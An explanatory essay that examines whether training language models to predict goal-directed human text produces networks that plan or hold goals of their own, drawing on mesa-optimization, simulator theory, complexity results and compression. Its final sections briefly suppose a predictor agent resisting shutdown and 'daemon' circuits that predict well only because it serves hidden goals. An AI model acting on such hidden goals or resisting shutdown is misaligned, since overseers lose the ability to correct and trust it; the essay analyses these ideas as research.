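# Does accurately predicting agents require simulating or becoming an optimizer?

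## The argument and the terms it uses

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, much of it by people who wanted something, such as a lawyer asking for a lighter sentence, a chess player defending her own moves, or a teenager who needs money. Some researchers in AI safety argue that nothing can predict such people well without working out what they would do to get what they want. They add that a network that does this may itself become a system that pursues goals, even though nobody set out to build one. Other researchers accept the claim about prediction but reject the claim about goals, and some doubt both.

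### Prediction, scoring and sampling

The network receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In one run from input to output, called a forward pass, it uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token that might come next. Training scores these probabilities against the token that actually comes next. *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), gives the example "The answer is a question", which provides four predictions to score. The network predicts "answer" from "The", "is" from "The answer", and so on.

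The score is the log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that did come next. In bits (logarithms to base 2), a probability of one half costs 1 bit, one quarter costs 2, and one in a thousand costs about 10. Over a text of n tokens the average is

L = −(1/n) · Σ log₂ p(token t | tokens 1 to t−1)

and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes the network's internal numbers (its weights) in many small steps that lower L.

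Average log loss is lowest when a predictor's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Suppose a person answers "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" otherwise. A predictor that gives those odds has an average loss of 0.88 bits. One that puts 99 percent on "yes" averages 2.0 bits, because its loss is very large whenever the answer is "no". janus uses this property to distinguish the ideal predictor, which spreads its probability whenever the text so far leaves the matter open, from a system that tries to maximize some payoff, which has no reason to become more random when it is unsure.

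To generate text, a program picks a token according to the network's probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the text is as long as desired. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the prompt "The actress that played Rose in the 1997 film Titanic is named…", where a good guess at the next word also answers a question.

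"Next-token prediction" can refer to training, where the network continues text that others wrote, or to this sampling loop, where it continues its own output. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that the two should be distinguished. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes one practical effect of the difference. A predictor trained on many agents learns, correctly, that an agent's present action is evidence about which agent it is. If the loop happens to produce a blunder in a chess game, the predictor treats it as evidence that the player is weak and predicts weak moves from then on. Further training on the model's own output addresses the problem.

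### Optimizers, planners and mesa-optimizers

Most of the vocabulary for the rest of the argument comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system itself represents. For example, a fare-comparison website goes through the flights, rates them by price and lists the cheapest. A planner is an optimizer that searches through courses of action and judges them against a goal. A car's navigation system is a planner because it compares routes by how soon they reach an address.

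The definition concerns what happens inside a system, so behaviour alone cannot show whether a system meets it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but as Hubinger and colleagues point out, the cap does no searching; its designer did that. A network that writes a sensible travel plan may likewise be relying on patterns from training, with no search at all. "Risks from Learned Optimization" acknowledges that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that it is hard to tell whether a given network is one because researchers can read little of what goes on inside it.

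A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer produced by another optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). In machine learning, the training procedure is the base optimizer, and the trained network is a mesa-optimizer if it runs a search itself. Hubinger and colleagues call the mesa-optimizer's criterion the mesa-objective. No programmer specifies it, and it can differ from the score used in training. Humans are a familiar example. Evolution selected their brains for leaving descendants, but those brains make plans, and a couple who decide not to have children may be planning very well by a different criterion. Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison with evolution as an evocative analogy and do not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

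*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a related point. "Next-token predictor" describes what training selected for, but doesn't specify which algorithm the network runs. Similarly, a person doing sums is doing arithmetic, even though evolution selected for reproduction. Being trained to predict therefore doesn't rule out that a network is a planner, though this argument gives no reason to think that it is one.

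### The argument in five steps

1. People pursuing goals, that is, planners, wrote much of the text that language models learn to predict.
2. Predicting such text well takes at least as much computation as writing it.
3. The most compact or most general program that predicts it well contains a planner.
4. Training therefore finds a network that plans.
5. A network that plans has goals of its own, or easily acquires them.

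The argument is about training by prediction. The leading models of 2026 are trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for how well they accomplish a task, so a goal in one of those models may not have come from prediction.

Step 1 is close to uncontroversial. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) starts from the same premise, that people write with an intent to communicate and with beliefs about the world. janus qualifies it by noting that writers are often irrational or just following habit, that different passages serve contradictory aims, and that many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, serve no aim at all. These qualifications are compatible with a claim about "much" of the text, but a network that treated every author as a perfect planner would predict text badly.

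*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example for step 2. A physics student interviews an old professor, who thinks in silence and then answers. To predict a novel answer the first time it appears, a system has to predict the silent thoughts, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. This is hard to fault as a claim about near-perfect prediction, and some text is even harder to predict than to write, such as a list of large numbers each followed by its prime factors. But log loss also rewards partial success. A network that knows no physics can still do well on the professor's grammar and on his habit of starting with "Well", so how much reasoning training requires depends on how low the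 loss has to go.

There is experimental support for the weaker claim that extra computation helps in predicting people. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, the researchers let models write out reasoning before predicting what a person would say next, and rewarded the reasoning only if it raised the probability of the real reply. These models did better than models fine-tuned on the replies in the ordinary way. This result doesn't establish whether any of the reasoning was planning.

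Step 3 appeals to compactness or to generality. The thought about compactness is that a short search procedure can stand in for a long table of answers. For generality, Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose that tasks come in N kinds, each of which needs a completely different way of acting. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, where each bit halves the set of candidate solutions. It can spend f(x) of them on building a searcher that contributes x fresh bits to every task, and it has to spread the rest over the N kinds as ready-made habits. Each task then gets

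(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. With invented numbers, let P be 1,000 and let a searcher worth 10 bits cost 200. If there are 10 kinds of task, habits alone supply 100 bits to each and habits plus searcher only 90, so the searcher is a waste. If there are 1,000 kinds, the figures are 1 and 10.8.

The authors call several of the model's assumptions questionable. Internet text is certainly diverse enough for the large-N case. But the result is hard to apply to a predictor, because the model describes a system that has to act well, while a predictor has to match what writers did, which may be far from the best they could have done. Search helps a predictor only where the writers also searched, or where it produces the same words with little computation.

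Even if the best program contains a planner, step 4 can fail because training may never find that program. Gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, so Hubinger and colleagues ask whether a fairly steady series of them leads to a mesa-optimizer. A search algorithm may not lower the loss at all until much of it is in place. They also expect any limit on running time to favour precomputed rules over search, and a single forward pass imposes such a limit. In 2019, developers used far more computation to train many of their models than to run them, and Hubinger and colleagues thought those models were more likely to become networks of highly tuned heuristics.

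### Where the goals would come from

The earliest of the three texts behind step 5 is the "Human modeling" passage in section 2.1 of the 2019 paper, where Hubinger and colleagues consider tasks that involve people. People often act as optimizers, so reasoning about them will probably involve reasoning about optimization, and a system that can do this is "likely also capable of reusing that same machinery to do optimization itself". Predicting a person might even require the predictor to contain a process like human judgment, including human motives. The task doesn't have to be explicitly about people. If people generated the training data, a model of people is a good starting point for predicting any of it. Language models closely fit this description, though the paper deals mostly with reinforcement learning.

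The passage is two short paragraphs, and every sentence in it contains "likely" or "might". It also doesn't show that a model able to reuse the planning machinery would do so. Planning used for prediction already has a criterion, the author's. Reusing the machinery would require another criterion, and training on log loss doesn't obviously produce one.

Yudkowsky was blunter in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons why advanced AI is so hard to make safe. In item 32, he says that imitating human words probably can't produce a powerful system by itself, because words are only the surface of thought. The exception is a system "powerful enough to contain inner intelligences figuring out the humans", which he says would no longer work as imitative human thought. He asserts that strong prediction needs an inner intelligence but does not argue for it.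 Item 16 bears on which goal such an intelligence would have. Yudkowsky holds that training hard on an exact loss does not make that loss the system's own aim, and his evidence is again that humans do not pursue genetic fitness. On his view, then, a predictor that came to have goals would probably care about something other than prediction.

The supplement to the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It goes further, claiming that training AIs purely for prediction "would eventually induce them to steer". It gives two reasons. First, a predictor would need internal parts that steer its attention to what matters in a problem. Second, the best way to predict is often to act on the world, as a scientist does by running an experiment. Steering attention is a kind of optimization, but it optimizes the use of the network's own resources and doesn't imply a goal in the outside world. In ordinary prediction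 training, a network can't improve its predictions by acting on the world. As janus points out, nobody samples the network's output during that training, so the output has no consequences that could lower the loss.

### The rule and the characters

*Simulators* also contains the distinction that critics of step 5 use most. The simulator is the trained network, viewed as a rule for extending a text by one token. Simulacra are the characters and other things that appear when the rule runs in the sampling loop. janus compares the rule to the laws of physics, which govern a student's behavior but aren't shown to lack the student's knowledge when the student fails an exam. On this view, the scheme in a story about a scheming villain belongs to the villain. The network would as readily continue a story about someone with the opposite aims, and it will write that the villain fails through an oversight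 if such stories usually go that way. janus generalizes this into a "prediction orthogonality thesis", the thesis that a predictor can simulate agents with any objectives and any degree of competence, up to a limit set by the model's power.

*Heads or Tails* (2025) defines the terms more carefully and adds the referent, the thing being simulated. A simulated chess champion is then a good or bad likeness of the champion. The paper also notes that researchers disagree about whether language models can or do simulate certain systems.

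Given this distinction, goal-directed text does not by itself show that the network producing it is goal-directed. The distinction also doesn't settle how the network computes each step, so a rule that animates characters may or may not contain a planner. janus lists as an open question whether a predictor would keep its prediction objective or develop a different one.

In practice, the rule also affects how the characters behave. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, had language models play characters in worlds built from books and scripts, and compared each choice with what the same model produced without the persona. In about three out of four choices, the model's default was already something the persona would accept. Where they differed, the model was more cautious than the character would have been. Such a default may come from prediction or from later training, but it is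 a property of the simulator.

### Three conclusions

Discussions of the argument often confuse three conclusions, which the example of a radio commentator at a chess match can illustrate. She may expect an attack because she knows the champion likes to attack. She may work through the position herself, find the champion's best move, and announce it before it is played. Or she may want the champion to win, and cough to warn the champion when a blunder is near.

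The conclusion that the network contains a model of planners corresponds to knowing that the champion attacks. It needs step 1 and only modest versions of steps 2 and 4. Information about an author's aims has to lower the loss, and training has to pick that information up. Steps 3 and 5 aren't needed, since stored associations between aims and behaviour would be enough. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defends a claim of about this strength. It argues that language models can in some contexts simulate goal-directed behaviour, and that in those contexts they have beliefs and goals in the same sense that a robot's motion planner does. It denies that this makes them human-like in general.

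The claim that the network runs a planning process while it predicts, as the commentator does when she works through the position, requires steps 1 to 4 in their strongest form. Even then, the options and the criterion would be those of whoever wrote the text, and they would change with the next document.

Only the conclusion that the network pursues a goal needs all five steps, because it requires the network to have its own criterion, one that stays in place when the author changes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) lists several things a capable language model might be internally, including a model of token transitions, a predictive model of the world, and an agent maximizing long-run predictive accuracy. Of these, only the agent has a goal, and it should behave differently from the others when it gets the chance. According to janus, it would produce text that makes later text easier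 to predict, try to become a better predictor, and resist being shut down.

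## Why predicting text can be harder than writing it

Step 2 of the argument is that predicting a text takes at least as much computation as writing it. Part of this is easy to show for exact prediction, because anything that gives the right probability to every next token can also write text by sampling one token after another. An exact predictor therefore needs at least as much computation as the most efficient way of producing the same kind of text. It can still need less than the actual author used. For example, a bookkeeper who adds up a column on her fingers gets the same total as a calculator, and a predictor could work like the calculator.

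The reverse doesn't hold. Some texts take almost no work to write, and nobody knows a feasible way to predict them.

### Products, primes and hashes

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, imagines a web page that lists the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. The writer picks 89 and 97, multiplies them, and prints "8633, 89, 97". A predictor that has seen only "8633" has to find a divisor before it can put its probability on "89". Trying the primes in order takes 24 divisions, which is still manageable. With primes of several hundred digits, the writer's multiplication takes a computer a fraction of a second, and no known method lets an ordinary computer recover the factors in any reasonable time. (The last number on each line is easy again, since the predictor can divide.)

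His other example uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of gibberish. Computing the hash is quick, but recovering the text from a good hash generally requires trying one text after another. A page that lists hashes, each followed by its original text, is therefore easy to write but hard to predict, like the list of primes. Yudkowsky concludes that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than whatever generated the text.

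Such pages are rare, but he also points to the results section of a scientific paper and to news reports. Tom Shlomi, commenting on the post, adds that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. These cases mix two kinds of difficulty, missing information and limited computation. If the text so far doesn't settle how an election went, even an ideal predictor can only assign probabilities, and it will lose some bits however much it computes. In the list of primes, the product determines the factors, so an ideal predictor would lose nothing on them. A real one loses a lot only because it can't do the computation.

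### One-way functions

In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the primes example for one-way functions. They credit the example's use in this setting to a 2023 paper by Wu. A function f is one-way if f(x) is easy to compute for every x but, given f(x) for a randomly chosen x, no feasible procedure has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same output. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though much of cryptography would fail if they didn't.

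Arnon and colleagues represent a language model as a stateless sequential sampler, which is a series of circuits, one for each position in the text. Circuit i receives the tokens before position i and fresh random bits, then outputs token i. "Stateless" means that only the visible text carries over from one step to the next. The circuits can have any design as long as their size grows no faster than a fixed power of the text's length. Drawing tokens from a predictor's probabilities turns it into such a sampler, so whatever is infeasible for these samplers is also infeasible for predictors.

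Now let X be a string of n random bits, and let the text be f(X) followed by X. Arnon and colleagues measure how far a sampler C is from the true distribution of texts L by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(L ‖ C) = average over texts y from L of log₂ [ L(y) / C(y) ]

A predictor's divergence is its total log loss on the text minus that of an ideal predictor. For long enough texts, every stateless sequential sampler of feasible size provably has a divergence of more than log₂ n bits.

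The proof is by contradiction. If some sampler did better, it could be used to break f. Someone who has the value y = f(x) and wants an input that produces it could give y to the sampler as if the sampler had written it. Because the sampler is stateless, it would continue just as it would after writing y itself. It would then write n more bits. If its divergence is at most log₂ n, those bits are a correct input with probability at least 1/n. A one-way function cannot be inverted that often, so no such sampler exists.

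For n = 1,000, the bound guarantees an excess loss of only about 10 bits over a 2,000-bit text, but the real excess can be much larger. A predictor that assigns even odds to each bit of X loses 1,000 bits on X, while an ideal predictor loses none on X if f never gives the same output for two different inputs.

The same text is easy to produce if the sampler can insert tokens anywhere, because it can write X first and then put f(X) in front of it, and each step is easy. All of the difficulty in this example therefore comes from having to write f(X) before X. But some text is hard to sample in any order fixed in advance, such as the output of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long random-looking string.

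Arnon and colleagues also give an exact condition for when left-to-right sampling is feasible, building on work by Vadhan and Zheng from 2012. The condition concerns the gap between how uncertain the text really is and how uncertain it looks, token by token, to a reader with limited computing power. Given the product, the primes are fully determined, but to such a reader they look like random digits. An efficient stateless sampler with a small error exists if and only if this gap is small. The condition covers even circuits designed with full knowledge of the target, so better training can't overcome a large gap.

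### The cost of not knowing what the writer knows

The person who writes f(X) followed by X has an advantage over the predictor because she remembers X while she writes f(X). A sampler that carries k bits of private notes from each step to the next has the same kind of advantage. Arnon and colleagues show that a stateless sampler can closely approximate such a sampler, but their construction makes the circuits larger by a factor of about 2^k, along with smaller factors for the length of the text and the number of possible tokens.

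The stateless sampler infers the probable contents of the notes from the visible text. It runs the original sampler's first step many times and keeps the notes from the runs that produced the right first token. It then does the same for each later token, starting each run from notes drawn from those it kept at the previous step. At the end of the text so far, it draws one of the remaining sets of notes and uses it to produce the next token. For this to be accurate, the number of runs has to grow in proportion to the number of possible notes, which is 1,024 for 10 bits and about 10^30 for 100 bits.

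A predictor therefore needs little extra computation when the writer has only a few private bits. A reporter who knows from the start whether the minister will resign has one bit that her readers lack, and a predictor can consider both cases. It can't feasibly consider all 2^100 values of a random 100-bit password. A novelist's plans would also take many bits to write down, but they are far from random and they show gradually in the text, so a predictor can probably infer much of them without listing every possible plan.

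The factor of 2^k may not always be necessary. The paper proves that a method that estimates the distribution of the notes from independent samples needs at least 3 · 2^(k−3) samples in the worst case, but this doesn't rule out smaller circuits that work in some other way. The construction predicts a writer by simulating her repeatedly, but a predictor can sometimes calculate the same probabilities directly.

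### A source with two states

A very small example shows such a calculation, and also shows that prediction can need more memory than generation. A machine has two states, A and B, and prints a 0 or a 1 at each step:

- In state A it prints 1, then stays in A or moves to B with probability 1/2 each.
- In state B it either prints 1 and stays, or prints 0 and moves to A, with probability 1/2 each.

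An observer sees the digits but not the states. After a 0, the machine is certainly in A. If n ones follow, the machine is still in A only if it stayed there n times, which has probability (1/2)^n. It could instead have moved to B at any of the n steps, and each of these n paths also has probability (1/2)^n. The odds of B against A are therefore n to 1, so the machine is in B with probability n/(n+1). Since B prints a 0 half of the time, the next digit is a 0 with probability n/(2(n+1)).

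| Ones since the last 0 | Chance of state B | Chance that 0 comes next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 9/20 |

The last column keeps rising towards 1/2 and never repeats a value. An exact predictor must therefore distinguish every value of n, which takes a counter with no upper limit, even though the machine has only two states. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) prove that if we group together all pasts that give the same probabilities for the future, an accurate predictor must at least distinguish the groups. This source has one group for every n. A language model can reread the digits, so it doesn't have to store the count, but it must recompute it at each step.

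*Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) introduces the same difference with a fox chasing a mouse. The mouse has a smaller brain than the fox, so it would benefit if some escape paths were easier to generate than to predict. The paper measures memory by the entropy of a machine's states, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to record which state the machine is in. By this measure, the two-state source needs 1 bit and its exact predictor needs about 2.7.

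The processes that Ruebeck and colleagues study are simpler still. In one, each digit differs from the last with a fixed probability, say 45 percent. An exact predictor has to store the last digit, which takes 1 bit. A generator can choose one step ahead whether the next digit will be a copy of the last one (10 percent of the time) or a fresh toss of a fair coin (90 percent), and it needs to store the last digit only when it is going to copy it. This takes about 0.57 bits, and Ruebeck and colleagues construct a generator that needs even less. They find that the difference in memory between prediction and generation is greatest when the digits are nearly independent, where an exact predictor has to track a dependence that hardly affects the next digit.

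Approximate predictions can be good enough, however, and they often require little memory. On the two-state source, a predictor with no memory has an average loss of 0.811 bits per digit. Storing only whether the last digit was a 0 reduces the loss to 0.689, and the exact predictor, with its unlimited counter, reaches 0.678. A predictor with four memory states, which counts to three and treats all longer runs alike, comes within a thousandth of a bit of the exact predictor.

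### How people and models compare

Most text contains neither hashes nor hidden two-state machines, so the difficulty of predicting ordinary text has to be measured. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people guess the most likely next token in passages from the web, showing them the correct token after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player. Practice hardly helped, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 percent.

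Some of the gap may exist because the players had not studied how words are split into tokens. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. But that filter also removed many rare names, and models may estimate how often those occur better than people do, so it is unclear why the gap shrank.

Training also scores the probability a model gives to the true next token, not whether that token is the one it ranks most likely. For a comparison closer to this measure, called log loss, Shlegeris and colleagues showed 54 people the true next token beside one proposed by GPT-2-small, a model with 117 million parameters, and asked for the odds that each was the true one. The loss estimated from their answers was worse than GPT-2-small's. The estimate is rough because participants could choose among only eleven levels of confidence, some found the scoring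 hard to follow, and people are bad at giving well-calibrated odds.

The same people could write far more coherently than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and use clues unrelated to whether the text makes sense. So a model can beat people at prediction without being able to do the thinking that went into the text.

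More recent work suggests that the models' advantage over people comes from predicting words that readers don't expect. People read a word faster when they expect it, so reading times give an indirect measure of their predictions. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, review studies that compare these times with the probabilities models assign. Up to about 2022, models that predicted text better also matched readers better. Among later and larger models, those that predicted text better matched readers worse, because they found such words predictable.

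Oh and Linzen attribute language models' superhuman next-word prediction mainly to memory. A child has encountered at most 100 million words of English by age 12, while developers trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. The model is therefore much more likely than a reader to continue "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo". Unlike readers, models can also recall the exact wording of a passage many pages back and predict it with probabilities close to 1 when it occurs again. Oh and Linzen call some of the evidence preliminary and correlational, but if they are right, much of the models' advantage has little to do with working out what an author is thinking.

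Predicting what was written also differs from predicting what a person would guess. In a cloze task, people supply the next word of an unfinished sentence, and earlier research found that they favour common words and words related to those they have just read. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares these answers with the predictions of the Pythia family of models. It cites several findings that large models diverge from people's answers, and says it is unclear which features of a model bring it closer to them.

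### Yudkowsky and Kulveit

Yudkowsky's examples lead him to the stronger conclusion that the task GPTs are trained on "is harder than being an actual human". Predicting a speaker's mistake requires working out which mistake is coming, which the speaker doesn't have to do. In his most extreme example, someone asked for random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". He suggests that a mind that had heard the first three words and read the speaker's whole social media history might give "mongo" a probability of 20 percent. Because this task differs from being a person, he would be surprised if GPTs ended up thinking as people do.

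Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, replied the next day. He agreed that training on human text doesn't cap a model at human intelligence, but he rejected Yudkowsky's argument for it. He argued that people and networks both have limited resources, so both face a problem of "cognitive economy", or where to use their computation to reduce prediction error the most. A mind that could foresee "mongo" would need so much data and computation that we can learn little from it about any system that training might produce. If a more modest mind read that a list of random numbers was coming, it would probably put very little effort into predicting them.

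Kulveit treats mistakes in the same way. The simplest way to predict systematic mistakes is often to reproduce the process that causes them, but there is little point in trying to predict random ones. In his view, limited resources can push a predictor either to think as the person does or to predict the person's words by a quite inhuman method, and the difficulty of the task doesn't determine which.

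Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a similar point with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move beforehand. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving a famous theorem. But a trained system that wins a third of its games, the rate expected from random play, has learned none of the skill that perfect play requires. He also asked whether a model becomes clever because it needs to be to predict what people would say, or because it copies the reasoning steps people write down. He expected the first explanation to dominate in the limit, but thought AI would transform the world well before then, so the question is empirical for practical purposes.

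Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to rebut the inference that a system trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he agreed that the task is harder than being human only in the sense that humans don't reach the best possible performance at it, which is true of nearly every task, including chess. Kulveit accepted that claim but still objected to the comparison of difficulty. Another reader objected that the title is about what GPTs are, while the argument is only about what they are trained to do.

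Yudkowsky is right on the narrow point that log loss can keep rewarding improvement past the level of the writer, as the primes show. For step 2, though, Kulveit's objection matters more. Training never reaches the lowest possible loss, and the results on one-way functions don't show how much of the remaining loss on ordinary text comes from computations that a network could learn. Much of it may come from details that no amount of thought could predict, or from regularities as easy to learn as the first three counts of the two-state source.

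When predicting text is harder than writing it, the extra work is inferring something the writer had and the predictor lacks, such as the primes, the hashed text or the current state of the machine. This can take a search. A network that recovered a hashed text by trying candidates and checking each against the hash would be an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But it would be searching over guesses about what produced the text, and judging them by whether they fit what is already on the page. It wouldn't be comparing courses of action, and its criterion wouldn't depend on what happened next. Predicting the two-state source doesn't even take a search, since n/(2(n+1)) needs only a count and a division. If the hidden cause is a person's goal, a predictor has to infer the goal in the same way, and it may then also have to work out what someone with that goal would do, which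 is the only step that could require planning.

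## Whether the shortest description of a planner's behaviour contains a planner

According to step 3 of the argument, the most compact or most general program that predicts planners well will contain a planner. The appeal to compactness has a mathematical basis, because predicting text and compressing it are almost the same task. But log loss rewards a short code for the text, not a short program for predicting it.

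### Prediction as compression

Imagine all texts of some fixed length in alphabetical order along a line from 0 to 1, where each text takes up a stretch as long as the probability the predictor gives it. A binary fraction that falls inside a text's stretch identifies that text, and narrower stretches need more digits. This technique, arithmetic coding, needs at most

−log₂ p(text) + 2

bits. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the first term is just the total log loss. If a predictor loses 5,000 bits on a book, the compressed book takes up at most 5,002.

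*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that a compressor can also be turned into a predictor if it preserves order, meaning that the codes sort in the same order as the texts. If the decompressor is fed random bits, a text with a k-bit code comes out with probability at least 2^(−k), because that is the probability that the bits start with its code. The loss on the text is therefore at most k bits. Preserving order makes the next-token probabilities easy to calculate. In sorted order, all texts that begin with "The answer" are consecutive, and so are the random strings that decompress to them. A binary search finds the first and last of these strings, and their share of all strings is the probability of that beginning. A feasible predictor within δ bits of the lowest possible loss therefore yields a feasible order-preserving compressor within δ +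 2 bits of the theoretical minimum length. In the other direction, such a compressor within δ bits of the minimum length yields a predictor within δ bits of the lowest possible loss.

If one-way functions exist, a good compressor can't always be turned into a good predictor. Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches n random bits, x, to 2n bits, and the text is the stretched string followed by x. A compressor can keep only x, since the decompressor can recompute the rest, and no code can be shorter than n bits on average. But the first 2n bits look random to a feasible predictor reading from left to right, and Mazor and colleagues show that every feasible predictor of long texts loses nearly n bits more than an ideal one. With n = 1,000, the text compresses from 3,000 bits to 1,000, but a feasible predictor loses about 2,000. They also show that if one-way functions don't exist, even in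 a slightly weaker sense, any good compressor for text that is feasible to generate can be turned into an approximately good predictor.

The shortest description of what someone wrote may not help predict it. Log loss also doesn't measure the predictor's length. A huge table and a tiny program that give the same probabilities get the same score, so any preference for the tiny program must come from another part of training.

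### A walker in a maze

A maze on a 10 by 10 grid shows how much a planner can shorten a description. Suppose a walker always takes a shortest route, with a fixed rule for ties, and a predictor has to name the walker's first move for any start and goal. There are 100 × 99 = 9,900 pairs of start and goal, and recording one of four directions takes 2 bits. A table of first moves therefore takes 19,800 bits, and every new maze needs a new table.

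The alternative is to store the maze and search it. Neighbouring cells share 180 borders, each with or without a wall, so 180 bits describe the maze. Suppose the search program takes 2,000 bits.

| | Table of first moves | Search program |
|---|---|---|
| One maze | 19,800 bits | 2,180 bits |
| 100 mazes | 1,980,000 bits | 20,000 bits |
| Work for one prediction | 1 look-up | up to 100 cells visited |

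Hubinger and colleagues use a maze for the same purpose but make a stronger claim. They suggest that pressure towards short programs could produce a general maze solver even if training only ever involves one maze and one route through it. They say the maze must be "sufficiently long and complicated", and the route would have to be very long. At 2 bits a move, a 40-move route takes 80 bits to write out, and a 2,000-bit solver is shorter only for routes of over 1,000 moves. The saving in the table above comes instead from the variety of starts and goals.

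The shortest program also needn't be a search. If the maze has no loops, a program can repeatedly block every dead end other than the start and the goal until none remain. The cells still open are the walker's route. This program is about as short as a search and makes the same predictions, but it never compares one route with another, so it is hard to call it an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

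### When built-in search pays

The toy model in Hubinger and colleagues makes the same trade-off in terms of training effort instead of length. In it, each of N kinds of task gets (P − f(x))/N + x bits of optimization, where f(x) is the training cost of an x-bit searcher. Let P be 1,000 again, but let every bit of search cost 50 bits of training, so f(x) = 50x. The total is then

1,000/N + x · (1 − 50/N)

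and the bracket is positive only if N is greater than 50. Below that, the best choice is no search at all. Above it, the best choice is to spend the whole budget on a 20-bit searcher and nothing on habits.

The switch is sudden because each extra bit of search takes the same number of bits to describe. If later bits of search take more than early ones, say f(x) = 2.5x², then with 50 kinds of task the best choice is to use 250 bits on a 10-bit searcher and the remaining 750 on habits. Each task then gets 15 bits from habits and 10 from search, or 25 in total, compared with 20 from either method alone. A mixture like this seems more plausible for a real network than either extreme.

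The argument rests mostly on two other assumptions. One is that each kind of task needs a completely distinct way of acting. If habits carry over from one kind to another, as an author's grammar does to almost everything she writes, the effective N is smaller. Hubinger and colleagues admit that N depends on how finely one divides up the tasks. The other assumption is that the length of a searcher's description doesn't depend on N. They defend this on the grounds that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same everywhere. But a searcher also has to predict what its options would lead to, and the same search procedure can't plan both a chess attack and a divorce settlement without a good deal of information about each.

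The model also doesn't count the computation needed to run the search, although its authors note that available computing power limits x. Picking the best of 1,024 candidates supplies 10 bits, but supplying 20 bits requires about a million candidates if the searcher has to try them one by one.

### Length against running time

The most common formal measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, however long the program runs. Leonid Levin's measure also charges for time:

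Kt(y) = the smallest value of length(p) + log₂ time(p), over all programs p that output y

Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2002 speed prior assigns probabilities similarly. Roughly speaking, doubling a program's running time lowers its probability as much as making it one bit longer.

A logarithmic time penalty hardly affects the maze comparison. Visiting 100 cells adds about 7 bits to the search program's 2,180, while the table still needs 19,800. If the penalty is instead one bit per cell visited, on every prediction, the table can have the lower total after 178 predictions, because it is 17,620 bits longer but saves up to 99 visits each time. Whether the best program searches therefore depends on how the measure penalizes time, which people who appeal to "simplicity" in this debate often don't specify.

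The size of a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logic gates without loops, is one natural way to measure both the length of the instructions and the amount of computation, because a circuit needs 100 copies of a piece of machinery to run it 100 times. In *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, Christiano (2018) asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem, such as predicting his own behaviour, could be a "daemon", a system with goals of its own that predicts well only because doing so serves those goals. He suspected not, because a daemon has to work out whether it should predict well, and a circuit with the answer "yes" already built in would be smaller. He was fairly convinced that daemons are a real problem for programs chosen by length alone, regardless of how much computation they use.

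Christiano also explained why his intuition is hard to prove. The obvious proof would be a procedure that takes any daemon and efficiently produces a smaller circuit. No such procedure can exist if cryptography has scrambled the daemon's workings, even though a smaller circuit may exist.

His intuition counts against step 5 more than step 3. Removing the reasoning about whether to predict would still leave the computation that produces the prediction, and if Christiano plans, that computation might include planning. Hubinger and colleagues made a broader conjecture, which they called speculative, that no circuit of minimal size or depth can be a mesa-optimizer.

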